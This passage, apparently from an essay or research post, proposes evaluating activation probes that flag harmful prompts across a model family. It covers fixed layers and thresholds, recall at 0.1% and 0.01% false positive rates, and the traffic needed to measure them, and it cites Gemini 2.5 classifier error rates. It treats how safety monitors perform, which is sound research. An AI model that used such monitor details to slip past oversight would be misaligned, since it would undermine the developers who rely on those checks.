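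A similar study of activations would train the same kind of probe on the same examples for every model in a family, choosing the layer and threshold before testing. It would report recall at false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.01% on ordinary traffic, with separate results for short prompts, long prompts and agent runs. Measuring a rate of 0.01% to within about 10% takes roughly a million harmless exchanges, because at that rate a million exchanges produce only about 100 false flags. Developers have enough traffic for this, but outside researchers usually don't.

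They wouldn't need to disclose parameter counts, because the models' relative sizes would be enough to show whether error falls smoothly, levels off or starts to rise. Google could begin with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, which Kramár and colleagues have already compared as classifiers that read the text of a prompt. Flash had the lowest weighted error at 2.04%, compared with 2.21% for Pro, the most expensive of the three, and 3.71% for Flash-Lite.
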